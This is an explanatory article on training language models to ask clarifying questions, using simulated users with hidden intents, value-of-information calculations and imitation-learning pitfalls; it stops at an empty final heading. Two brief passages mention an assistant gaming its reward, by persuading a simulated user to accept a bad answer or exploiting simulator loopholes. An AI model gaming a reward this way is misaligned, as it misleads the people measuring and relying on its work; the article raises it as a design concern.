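# Training language models to ask clarifying questions with simulated users who have a hidden intent

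## How training with a simulated user's hidden intent works

People who ask a language model for help tend to leave out details. These often don't matter, but sometimes they determine whether the answer is useful. An assistant can find them out by asking a clarifying question before it answers. One way to train an assistant to do this is to have it practise with a second language model that plays the user. The second model's instructions contain a goal or preference that is hidden from the assistant, and the assistant scores well only if its final answer fits that goal or preference.

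*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe. The user doesn't mention their diet. A model that guesses might give a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, which a vegetarian can't use because it contains cured pork. A model that asks might first reply, "Do you eat meat, and is there anything you'd rather avoid?" It could then give one user carbonara and another a dish with aubergine. The extra turn takes up the user's time, so whether asking is better depends on how likely the user is to be vegetarian and how much trouble a wrong recipe would cause them.

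### Who sees what

The training set-up splits information between several models:

| Part | Reads the conversation | Reads the hidden intent | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | yes | no | questions and the final answer |
| User simulator | yes | yes | the user's turns |
| Informed demonstrator | the opening request only | yes | a reference answer |
| Scorer | yes | directly, or through the reference answer | the reward |

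Andukuri and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, as the assistant. A larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, played the user from a persona, a short biography that includes the person's tastes (one persona, June, owns a small bistro and enjoys art and music). GPT-4 read the persona and the request, but no conversation, and wrote a reference answer to suit that person. A conversation's score is the log probability that the assistant, as it was before this training, gives to the reference answer after reading the conversation. If a question reveals that the user is vegetarian, a reference answer with a meatless recipe becomes easier to predict, so the score rises.

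Other designs replace the reference answer with a judge, a model that reads the hidden intent and scores the result against it. In some tasks a program can do the scoring, for instance by running test cases on code. In each case the score has to depend on the intent, not on how pleased the simulated user sounds. Otherwise an assistant could earn a high score by persuading the simulated user to accept a bad answer.

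The hidden intent also has to contain enough detail for the simulated user to answer the assistant's questions. In *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) manually examined 360 simulated replies that looked unlike the human ones. In 37 of them, the question concerned something the intent didn't cover. For example, a simulated user whose intent was to find cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games could only repeat that intent when asked which types of game it liked. If many replies in training were like this, the assistant would get little credit for asking sensible questions.

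### The same thing in symbols

Before each conversation the trainer draws a hidden intent *z* at random from a distribution *p*(*z*). Write *h* for the visible history, meaning everything that user and assistant have written so far. The assistant picks its next reply *a* from a policy π(*a* | *h*), which is just the language model's distribution over replies. The user simulator picks its answer from a distribution that depends on *h*, *a* and also *z*. When the assistant commits to an answer the conversation ends, and the scorer hands out a reward *R*(*h*, *z*). Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

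*J*(π) = E[*R*(*h*, *z*)],

where the average runs over intents and over the random choices of both models.

The reward takes *z* as an input, but the policy does not. If a vegetarian and a meat-eater type the same sentence, the assistant receives the same *h* from both, so any policy treats them alike at the first turn. It can treat them differently at the second turn only if their replies differ, and a good question draws different replies from them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intent after the conversation is proportional to *p*(*z*) times the probability that a user with that intent would have written what this user wrote. A question that all users answer the same way therefore does not change the probabilities of the intents.

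This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker can't see part of the state and must act on what it has observed so far. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) define a POMDP for assistants in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*. Its state has three components: the complete task specification, an "intent state" that tracks how much of the specification the simulated user has revealed or refined, and the conversation. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn, it writes a message and may signal that it is ready to start work. In a separate thread, it also ranks 15 candidate specifications, one of which is the true one.

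The evaluation reward is 1.5 times the normalised rank of the true specification when the assistant commits (1 for top of the list, 0 for bottom), minus 0.02 per turn. Moving the true specification up one place adds about 0.107, which more than offsets the penalty for five turns. This leaves room for quite a lot of questions, but GPT-5.4 commits after one or two turns on average.

The set-up also resembles the older idea of an assistance game, in which a helper and a person share a reward that depends on parameters only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) cites a result that once the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the helper's best response is the same as solving a POMDP. A user simulator whose weights stay frozen during training meets this condition. The full game is harder because the person may also adapt to the helper.

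Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games in Minecraft, where an assistant helped build a house from one of about 10^400 possible plans, which only the builder could see. With a simulated builder, an assistant trained to copy a human helper placed about 3% of the house, while one trained on the game placed about 26%. Real participants rated the two assistants 1.7 and 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. The copying assistant had only about nine recorded sessions to learn from, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training on the game. The game-trained assistant also never asks questions in words, but instead watches the builder and takes corrections.

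Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a version for language models. The actions are chat messages, a prompted model plays the user, and another model judges whether the task was completed. The assistant has a reason to ask questions whenever the task is too complex to describe in one or two messages. *STaR-GATE* had combined most of these elements a year earlier, with a reference answer instead of a judge.

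### Three kinds of hidden intent

What *z* contains varies a lot between experiments.

The hidden intent can be one interpretation of an ambiguous request. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a search engine user types "Tell me about defender" and may mean an anti-spyware program, a television series or a vehicle. The list of candidates is short and the user knows exactly which one is right, so one or two questions usually settle it. The number of questions also depends on how much the user volunteers. If the assistant asks about the television series, a user who wants the software may just reply "No" or may add that they mean the software. Both replies fit the same intent, but the second identifies it. Wang and colleagues call this difference cooperativeness, and they found it unpredictable in the answers that crowd workers wrote.

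The hidden intent can be a personal preference, as with the recipe. In that case there is no short list of possible intents, responses fit the preference to varying degrees, and the user may never have put it into words.

The hidden intent can also be a missing detail of the task. Someone who wants cinema tickets has to give a date, a time and a number of seats, and an assistant that gets one of these wrong has failed outright. Dai and colleagues have a simulated shopper open with "I need something to keep him busy" when the item to buy is a toy excavator truck for children aged three and up. That could also count as a preference, since the line between the two isn't sharp. In practice they differ in how they are scored, because a program can check the number of tickets, but a person or a model has to judge whether a recipe suits June.

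### Three ways to change the model

Nearly all the training work on clarifying questions uses one of three procedures.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make an example reply more probable given the conversation so far, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word). People often write the example replies, but a model can also generate them. Andukuri and colleagues sampled ten conversations for each pair of persona and request, then fine-tuned on the one with the best score. They left the simulated user's lines out of the loss so that the assistant learned to ask and answer without also learning to talk like the user.

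Preference tuning works on pairs: one history, a better reply *a*⁺ and a worse one *a*⁻. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of its starting point, π₀, and computes a margin

*m* = β [log(π(*a*⁺ | *h*) / π₀(*a*⁺ | *h*)) − log(π(*a*⁻ | *h*) / π₀(*a*⁻ | *h*))].

Training lowers log(1 + e^(−*m*)), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The constant β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. DPO teaches the model to ask questions or make confident guesses, depending on which kind of reply is marked as better in the pairs.

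Reinforcement learning scores the outcomes of the assistant's actions and makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular variant. The trainer samples a group of conversations from the same starting point, scores each one, subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every assistant turn in an above-average conversation more likely and every assistant turn in a below-average conversation less likely. If all the conversations in a group get the same score, the assistant learns nothing from them.

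Suppose each group shares one hidden intent *z* and each turn carries a small penalty. In a group where the user eats meat, guessing carbonara scores slightly higher than asking because it saves a turn. In a vegetarian group, it scores far lower. The assistant can learn whether asking is better overall only from the mix of groups. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts this comparison because it scales up the small advantage of guessing in the first group to roughly the size of the large advantage of asking in the second. Some implementations omit the division for reasons like this.

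Dai and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a 9-billion-parameter model in their shopping task. When it committed to an answer, the untrained model ranked the right product first 15.2% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 19.6% and reinforcement learning to 23.6%. The standard errors for the trained models are above two points, so the gain from reinforcement learning over the untrained model looks real, but the difference between the two methods could be noise.

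### From scripted users to prompted questions

Simulated users with hidden goals predate current language models. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) described a simulated user with a goal and an agenda. The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say, with constraints to state and facts to request above a goodbye at the bottom. The simulator takes items off the top and adds new ones in response to the dialogue system. A dialogue policy trained with this simulator completed over 90% of tasks with human subjects.

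The agenda model was originally a probabilistic framework, and *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects to the common description of these simulators as scripted. Many later versions did fill the model with hand-written rules, though. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) built a simulator for booking cinema tickets. It samples a goal from a database that they compiled from 280 annotated dialogues, and the system being trained is not given that goal. At the end, the simulator checks the booking against its constraints and returns success or failure.

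Their case for reinforcement learning over imitation still applies. Recorded dialogues cover a limited set of situations, and learning from scratch with real users takes more conversations than anyone can collect. They also warned that a system could learn to exploit loopholes in a simulator built from data, which would make its measured success misleading. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) names the gap between simulator and human as the main limitation of the approach.

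These systems could not handle an open request. The ticket agent worked from a fixed list of 29 slots, such as theatre and start time, so it never had to work out what information might be missing. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes agenda-based simulation as infeasible for more complex tasks without an explicit agenda, and even a request for a pasta recipe is such a task.

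Large language models removed that restriction, first on the asking side. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-4 to question people about their preferences. Each participant had five minutes in one of three domains: which online articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up edge cases for the person to judge. It then read the transcript and predicted the person's answers on new cases. The score was the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. The study had 388 participants.

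Questioning did better than the written paragraph in 6 of 10 settings on the final measure, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards speed. The conference version, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), states the result only for open questions, which beat every alternative on articles and email addresses and matched them on the bread. Participants found being questioned no more tiring than writing, and often less so. Most combinations of domain and method had 20 to 30 people, so the margins are rough. The differences after the full five minutes are mostly weaker than those on the speed measure, so part of the benefit seems to be getting a decent picture of the person sooner.

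People don't always know their own rules. In the email task run by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A simulated user avoids this problem because its preference is written out in a prompt. The researchers also tried personas in place of participants, and GPT-4 imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions.

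The experiment does not show whether a model would ask questions without being told to. GPT-4 was instructed to ask a question at every turn, so it never had to choose between asking and answering, and the procedure did not change its weights. Instructing a model to ask questions also does not guarantee good ones. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues used the open model Mixtral in the same role, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked more than ten further questions about it, covering emergency shelters, food storage and governance. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about how running builds resilience for emergencies.

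## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

When Mixtral asked one person more than ten questions about post-apocalyptic fiction, the later replies probably did little to improve its guesses about which articles that person would read. Decision theory measures the benefit of a question by its value of information, which is the expected utility of the best answer after hearing the reply, minus the expected utility of the best answer now. The assistant should ask when this value exceeds the cost of the question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

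### Working out the value of a question

Let *b*(*z*) be the assistant's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each hidden intent *z* after reading the conversation. Let *U*(*z*, *a*) be the utility of answer *a* to a user with that intent. If the assistant has to answer now, the best it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of E[*U*(*z*, *a*)],

where the average runs over intents drawn from *b*. The reply to a question *q* changes the belief to *b*′. The assistant doesn't know the reply in advance, so it averages over the replies it might get:

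VoI(*q*) = E[*V*(*b*′)] − *V*(*b*).

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models and subtracts a fixed cost for each question. The model asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise it answers.

In the pasta recipe example, suppose the user is vegetarian with probability 0.3. A recipe that matches their diet scores 1, one that doesn't scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Without asking, the assistant does best by guessing carbonara, which scores 0.7 on average. If it asks, it always finds the matching recipe and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The value of the question is the gain before the penalty, 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so asking is better as long as the penalty is less than 0.3.

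With only two diets, the value of asking equals the probability that the best guess is wrong. If a question has a cost of 0.1, it is worth asking when the probability that the user is vegetarian is between 0.1 and 0.9. Asking only helps if the user gives a usable reply, so if one user in five says "whatever you think", a value of 0.3 drops to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

Leaving aside the drawbacks of asking, the value of information is never negative, provided that the assistant updates its belief correctly and the reply changes nothing except that belief. This is because the assistant could always ignore the reply and give the answer it already had in mind. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this. The value is zero if the same answer is best whatever the user says. It is also zero if the assistant doesn't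 use the reply, so a model has to learn both to ask questions and to use the replies.

### Information gain is a different measure

Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, which doesn't depend on the utility *U*. The information gain of a question is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief, *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*z*) log₂ *b*(*z*), which measures uncertainty in bits.

In the recipe example, the question about diet provides 0.88 bits of information and is worth 0.3. Suppose the assistant instead asks whether the user's kitchen is white, and half of all kitchens are. The answer provides a full bit, but the kitchen's colour doesn't affect how good any recipe is, so the question is worth nothing even though the user still has to answer it.

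A nut allergy is the opposite case. Say 2% of users have one, and a dish with nuts scores −50 for them and 1 for everyone else. A nut-free dish scores 0.8 for everyone. Asking about allergies yields only about 0.14 bits of information, because the assistant is already 98% sure of the reply. If it doesn't ask, the nut dish averages 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, so the best choice is the nut-free dish at 0.8. If it asks, 98% of users get the dish worth 1 and the rest get the one worth 0.8, which averages 0.996. The question is therefore worth 0.196, nearly twice the penalty for asking it. The gain comes from giving the better dish to the people who can eat it, not from preventing allergic reactions, since the best choice without asking was already nut-free.

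A confidence threshold also fails in this case, because an assistant that asks until it is 95% sure of the user's intent would never ask about nuts if it starts at 98%. Dong and colleagues tested this by varying the stakes in a guessing game. The model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In their worked example, each question carried the same penalty in both games, and their method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a method using a confidence threshold had stopped.

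Information gain works well when the task is to identify something. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is a special case of value of information, in which the reward is the log of the probability that the assistant assigns to the true intent. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tests a task close to that case. GPT-4 had to use yes-or-no questions to find which of ten equally likely products a simulated shopper wanted, and only the right product earned a reward. It proposed eight questions at a time and asked the one with the highest information gain. After three questions, it did better than ordinary prompting did after four.

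In that game, the value of information calculated only one step ahead is the same for a good first question and a bad one. A question that splits the ten products five and five raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/10 to 2/10, and so does a question that separates one product from the other nine. But the even split provides 1 bit of information and the uneven one 0.47, and splitting as evenly as possible each time finds the product in at most four questions. Information gain is the better guide here because it includes progress that improves the guess only after later questions.

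### What the assistant could do instead

Besides asking or guessing, an assistant can give a hedged answer that covers several intents. For the pasta request, it could send both recipes. Every user would get a suitable recipe but would have to read extra text. If the extra reading lowers the reward by *d*, the reward is 1 − *d*, which is higher than the reward for asking when *d* is below 0.1. A hedge can also be a single dish that everyone finds acceptable, like the nut-free one. In the allergy example, the reward for this hedge is 0.8, compared with 0.896 for asking.

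The assistant can also send a draft and let the user correct it. Only users who get the wrong recipe then have to reply, whereas everyone has to answer a question. Suppose the assistant sends carbonara and a share *r* of the vegetarians write back. If having to read and correct the wrong recipe lowers the score by *k* for each of them, the average is 0.7 + 0.3 × *r* × (1 − *k*). When all of them write back, sending the draft is better than asking as long as *k* is below 1/3, and it averages 0.94 at *k* = 0.2. If only 70% write back at the same *k*, the average falls to 0.868 and asking is better.

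Stating the assumption ("I've assumed you eat meat") adds only a few words and makes a mistake easier to spot, so it raises *r* and lowers *k*. It can help even if the user never writes back. Suppose the assistant gives everyone the nut dish with a clear warning, and allergic users who read the warning don't cook it, so they score 0 instead of −50. If all the allergic users read it, the average score is 0.98, compared with 0.896 from asking. If one in ten of them misses it, the average falls to 0.88, and asking again scores higher.

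People make roughly this trade-off. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) showed 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, name only one kind of drink the customer might want, or ask what the customer was after. There were four or eight drinks, and the customer's taste was either nearly certain or a toss-up. With eight drinks, participants tended to name only the likely kind when the taste was nearly certain, and asked more often when it was a toss-up. With four drinks, they responded to a toss-up by listing everything more often, rather than by asking more often.

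In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out an instruction. Any uncertainty raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty made no further difference. Making the possible mistake more serious, for example breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. The formula would give much more weight to that difference, although people may be more careful in real situations than their ratings of imagined ones suggest.

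### Estimating the value with a language model

To use the formula, an assistant needs a list of intents, a probability for each, a prediction of the user's reply and a utility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get all of these by prompting a language model, in a method called REVOIR that requires no training. In their question-answering test, the model does the following at each turn:

1. It proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores become probabilities.
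2. It writes five candidate questions and simulates a reply to each from a user with each of the five intents.
3. After each simulated reply, it updates the probabilities, writes the answer it would then give and scores that answer against the intents.
4. It asks the best question if the average score, minus the cost of the messages, is higher than the score for answering now.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the average in step 4, before subtracting the value of answering now, but the decision is the same. If the user can correct an answer, the model also simulates the correction, so the value of answering includes the effect of what the user might say next. The cost comes from a word budget. With a budget of 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, shorter messages have zero cost, and the cost of a longer one rises linearly to 1 at twice the budget.

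REVOIR was tested on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with a simulated user who knows which reading is right. A judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.495. An assistant that was shown the correct answer and rephrased it scored 0.619, which left little room for improvement. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions and 0.553 with between five and six. A version that used information gain scored 0.526 with two questions and peaked at 0.540, and it asked nine questions at the largest budget. REVOIR's answers were only slightly better, and its clearer benefit is that it stops asking sooner.

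REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. At one of the larger budgets, it asked 2.4 questions instead of 5.2 and received 1.2 corrections, and its score rose slightly. At the smallest budget, the total number of questions and corrections rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The information-gain version only cut its questions from 8.2 to 7.8 at that larger budget, and it also received 1.5 corrections. Telling a model to reason before deciding was not a substitute for REVOIR. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above the low setting.

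In one case, hedged answers did better than clarifying questions. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, the model named actors from five versions. The judge did not deduct points for length, which is equivalent to setting *d* to zero.

In the second benchmark, ADAPT, an assistant cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences, the same as an assistant that always asks, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. A model fine-tuned to ask questions had reached 44%. When the prompt included example users, REVOIR rose to 59% for those users and 56% for new ones. The examples improved its initial estimates of users' preferences, so part of its lead comes from information about what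 people tend to want.

Both benchmarks assume that the user has a fixed intent and answers truthfully. In CondAmbigQA, the results held up when the simulated user dismissed one question in five. Nine people read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. They would have accepted the other ten answers, six of which conflicted with the hidden intent. If real users accept mistakes like these, *r* is lower than in the simulation and drafts are worth less than they appear.

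Another limitation, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge, is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose someone wants a cinema ticket, four dates and four times are equally likely, and the assistant scores 1 for the exact ticket and 0 for any other. A guess is right one time in 16. Asking for the date raises this to one in four, a gain of 0.19. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, the assistant won't ask and will score 0.06 on average. Asking for both the date and the time would have scored 0.6 after penalties.

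The model's estimates of how much a question will help can also be too optimistic. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one series with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 against the alternative's 3.65 when the penalty per question was 0.05, but 1.38 against 2.28 when the penalty was 0.10. At 0.20 it scored -0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. If the method calculated the value of asking exactly, it would do no worse on average than not asking, so the model probably overestimated how much the replies would help.

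### Measuring the value afterwards

Dai and colleagues measure how far a conversation moved the assistant towards the right specification and apply a penalty for the turns it took. They don't calculate a question's value before the assistant asks it. Starting from a vague request, 14 models ranked the right specification first 22% of the time on average in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line tasks.

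When the shopping task opened with a more concrete request, 50 human assistants found the right product 48% of the time, while the best model managed 37%. Dai and colleagues then gave the models the human assistants' transcripts and had them guess again. The models' median score rose from around 25% to 49.5%. Because the same models guessed both times, the gain of about 24 points came from what the humans had found out. This is about the closest the study comes to directly measuring the value of better questions, although it covers only five products.

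The training results are another reason to distinguish a question's value from its information gain. Reinforcement learning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's evaluation reward from 0.24 to 0.62, but its total information gain per conversation fell from 0.29 to 0.15, where 1 would mean going from complete uncertainty to certainty. The share of conversations that the model ended confident in the wrong product fell from 53% to 19%. If information gain is measured from the model's own beliefs, becoming sure of something false counts as a gain, so a training reward based on information gain could reward false confidence.

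The simulated user in this study starts with an incomplete intent. A separate model, which knows the target product, rewrites that intent after each turn as the conversation brings up new details. A question about a detail the user hasn't considered yet may get "no preference", even though the same question would be useful three turns later. When Dai and colleagues gave the user a fixed intent from the start, GPT-5.4's reward rose from about 1.0 to 1.22 and it needed two fewer turns. The value of a question therefore depends partly on how well users know what they want, and the formula above assumes they already know.

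### The prior, the utility and the user's patience

An assistant in real use doesn't know how common each intent is, and small errors in this prior can matter a lot. In the allergy example, suppose the assistant believes that one user in 1,000 has an allergy when the true figure is one in 50. The nut dish then appears to be worth 0.949, and the answer to the question appears to add only 0.05, so the assistant serves nuts without asking. This actually earns −0.02 on average, while asking would have earned 0.896. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. REVOIR also considers only the intents the model thinks of, so if the true one isn't among the five, a question that would reveal it gets no credit for doing so.

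Whoever builds the system partly chooses the utility. In the shopping task of Dai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B earned similar rewards of 0.71 and 0.68, but GPT-5.4 put the right product first 13% of the time, compared with 32% for Qwen3.5-27B. The reward still gives most of the points when the right product is ranked second or third, so GPT-5.4 loses little by missing first place. Missing first place may matter more to a shopper who receives the wrong toy truck.

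The user's patience is the least certain of these quantities. Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally and call this a simplification. In their experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best hand-tuned policy was to ask until 90% confident when the penalty per question was 0.01, and to ask nothing when it was 0.20. Dai and colleagues penalized each turn in evaluation but not in reinforcement learning, where the only incentive to stop was a penalty for reaching 15 turns without committing. None of these figures comes from measuring how much a question bothers a real person.

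The burden of a clarifying question probably varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites human–computer interaction research in which the effect of an interruption depended on its timing. Tsvilodub and colleagues add that asking a question can make a person look incompetent, and that there is no obvious common unit for measuring both a wasted minute and a broken door.

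## Why copying well-informed answers teaches a model to guess

An assistant that could calculate the value of every question would know when to ask one. Supervised fine-tuning on excellent replies seems to offer a shortcut. Writing an excellent reply is easier for someone who knows exactly what the user wants, so a trainer may show the demonstrator the hidden intent, as Andukuri and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 the persona. An assistant that copies replies written this way learns to guess. The argument goes as follows:

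1. The demonstrator sees the hidden intent *z* before writing a reply.
2. Someone who already knows the intent gains nothing by asking about it, so the value of information is zero and any cost makes asking a mistake. The example replies therefore contain no clarifying questions.
3. The assistant sees only the history *h*. Training fits it to the average of the demonstrator's replies over all the intents that are consistent with *h*.
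4. Questions have almost no probability in the replies that go into the average, so they have almost none in the average either. The assistant answers straight away, and wherever the demonstrator relied on the intent, the assistant has to guess.

None of this requires a bad demonstrator. Every reply in the training data can be ideal for the user it was written for.

### The average of informed replies

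The averaging follows from the training loss. Fine-tuning minimises the mean of −log π(*a* | *h*) over the example replies. For a given history, the intents behind the examples follow *P*(*z* | *h*), and the demonstrator's replies to each intent follow *P*(*a* | *h*, *z*). The expected loss at that history is therefore

−Σₐ [Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*) *P*(*a* | *h*, *z*)] log π(*a* | *h*).

The part in square brackets is a probability distribution over replies that doesn't depend on the model. A loss of this form is smallest when π equals that distribution, so the best possible imitator is

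π*(*a* | *h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*) *P*(*a* | *h*, *z*).

More examples bring the model closer to this average, but they don't change what the average is.

In the recipe example, 30% of users are vegetarian. An informed demonstrator writes carbonara for the meat-eaters and an aubergine dish for the vegetarians. The fitted model gives carbonara a probability of 0.7 and the aubergine dish 0.3, whoever is asking. If it samples its reply from these probabilities, it matches the user's diet 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always gives the most likely reply, everyone gets carbonara and it matches 70% of the time. Asking about diet would have scored 0.9 after the penalty for asking, but the model doesn't ask in either case.

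The formula averages the probabilities of the recipes, so the model outputs one recipe rather than a compromise dish. It also doesn't send both recipes or write "I've assumed you eat meat", because a demonstrator who knows the user's diet has no reason to do either.

Further imitation of the same examples cannot remove all of the training loss. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the smallest achievable gap between an informed teacher and an uninformed student is the mutual information between the teacher's output and the hidden information, given what the student sees. For the recipe, this gap is 0.88 bits, exactly the information that the question about diet would have provided. The training loss therefore levels off 0.88 bits above the demonstrator's own.

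The fitted model's probabilities don't show whether it lacks information. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heads with probability 50%. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Similarly, a 70/30 split between recipes could mean that the demonstrator picks between the dishes at random, regardless of the user, in which case there is nothing to ask about.

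Johnson and colleagues' solution is to train the model on pairs of independent expert answers to the same case and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model's probabilities already match the expert's, seeing the first answer doesn't change its prediction. With two informed replies written for the same user, a first reply of carbonara would raise the probability that the second is also carbonara from 0.7 to 1. If the demonstrator chose at random for each reply, the probability would stay at 0.7. Johnson and colleagues used this change in probability to detect false statements in a synthetic language task and unsafe moves in a grid world. An assistant could use it to detect that it lacks information, but would still need to learn what to ask.

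### An option that the teacher never uses

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the averaging result for agents that copy a better-informed teacher, and names the resulting discrepancy the imitation gap. The paper illustrates it with a set of doors. Suppose there are four. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and the good door is chosen at random in each episode.

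A teacher who knows where the 2 is always opens that door. An agent that copies the teacher without this knowledge picks one of the three free doors at random and scores −2/3 on average. With *N* doors the average is −2(*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), which approaches −2 as *N* grows. Without the teacher's knowledge, an agent does best by learning the code and taking the 1 every time. Asking a clarifying question is like opening the door with the code. It brings a smaller reward than acting on the right information but a larger one than guessing, and the informed teacher never demonstrates it.

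When Weihs and colleagues trained agents on this task, imitation scored −0.59, while reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the score of an agent that avoids the risky doors and never finds the code. Standard ways of combining the two scored −0.17. The common method of starting with imitation and then switching to reinforcement learning does worse here than skipping the imitation, because the agent first has to unlearn its preference for the risky doors and then find the code by chance.

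Their own method, ADVISOR, earned the full reward of 1. It trains an auxiliary output by imitation alone, using only what the student can see, and measures how far this output is from the teacher's choice. The main agent imitates the teacher where the two agree and learns mostly from reward where they differ. In the recipe example, the model would copy how the demonstrator explains a cooking step but learn from reward which dish to offer or whether to ask. This is speculative, because the experiments were mainly on navigation, and Weihs and colleagues say that natural-language uses still need testing. They also designed the door task to expose the gap, so its size there is weak evidence of its size elsewhere.

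### Treating a guess as evidence

A second problem arises after the model guesses. A language model predicts each new word from all the text so far, including its own. In the training data, a demonstrator who knew the user's intent wrote the assistant's turns, so those turns were good evidence of what the user wanted. At deployment, the model writes them without access to the intent, so its later predictions can rely on a guess as if it were good evidence.

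*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the result self-delusion. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which opens the right one. A model trained on recordings of this expert picks a box at random, because it can't see where the prize is. It then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, since the opened box always contained it in the recordings, even though the correct probability is one half.

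The same thing happens if the assistant answers a request for pasta with "Since you are vegetarian". Write *a* for that statement and *o* for what the user says next. A model that has fitted the demonstrations perfectly will in effect update its belief about the diet as

*P*(*z* | *h*, *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(*z* | *h*) × *P*(*a* | *h*, *z*) × *P*(*o* | *h*, *a*, *z*).

The middle factor is the probability that the demonstrator would write *a* to a user with intent *z*. It should be included only when the demonstrator wrote *a*, not when the model did.

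Suppose the demonstrator writes "Since you are vegetarian" to 90% of vegetarians and, by mistake, to 1% of meat-eaters. The probability that this user is vegetarian starts at 30%. Once the model writes this statement, the probability implied by its predictions jumps to 97%, although the user hasn't said anything. The user then asks, "Could I add pancetta?", which 20% of meat-eaters would ask and 2% of vegetarians would, perhaps because they are cooking for someone else. The implied probability that the user is vegetarian is still 79% with the middle factor included, compared with 4% without it.

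Ortega and colleagues also simulated the problem over twenty rounds with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew the best machine and chose it in 60% of rounds. An imitator that counted its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong machine. An imitator that learned only from the payouts had mostly settled on the right machine by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the same pattern follows from the mathematics.

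According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), the delusion is small when the environment's responses reveal most of the hidden information, and large when the expert's actions do. For example, the reply "I eat meat, please start again" will correct most models, but if the user replies "Thanks", the model's own guess remains its main evidence of what the user wants.

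### Keeping the guess out of the evidence

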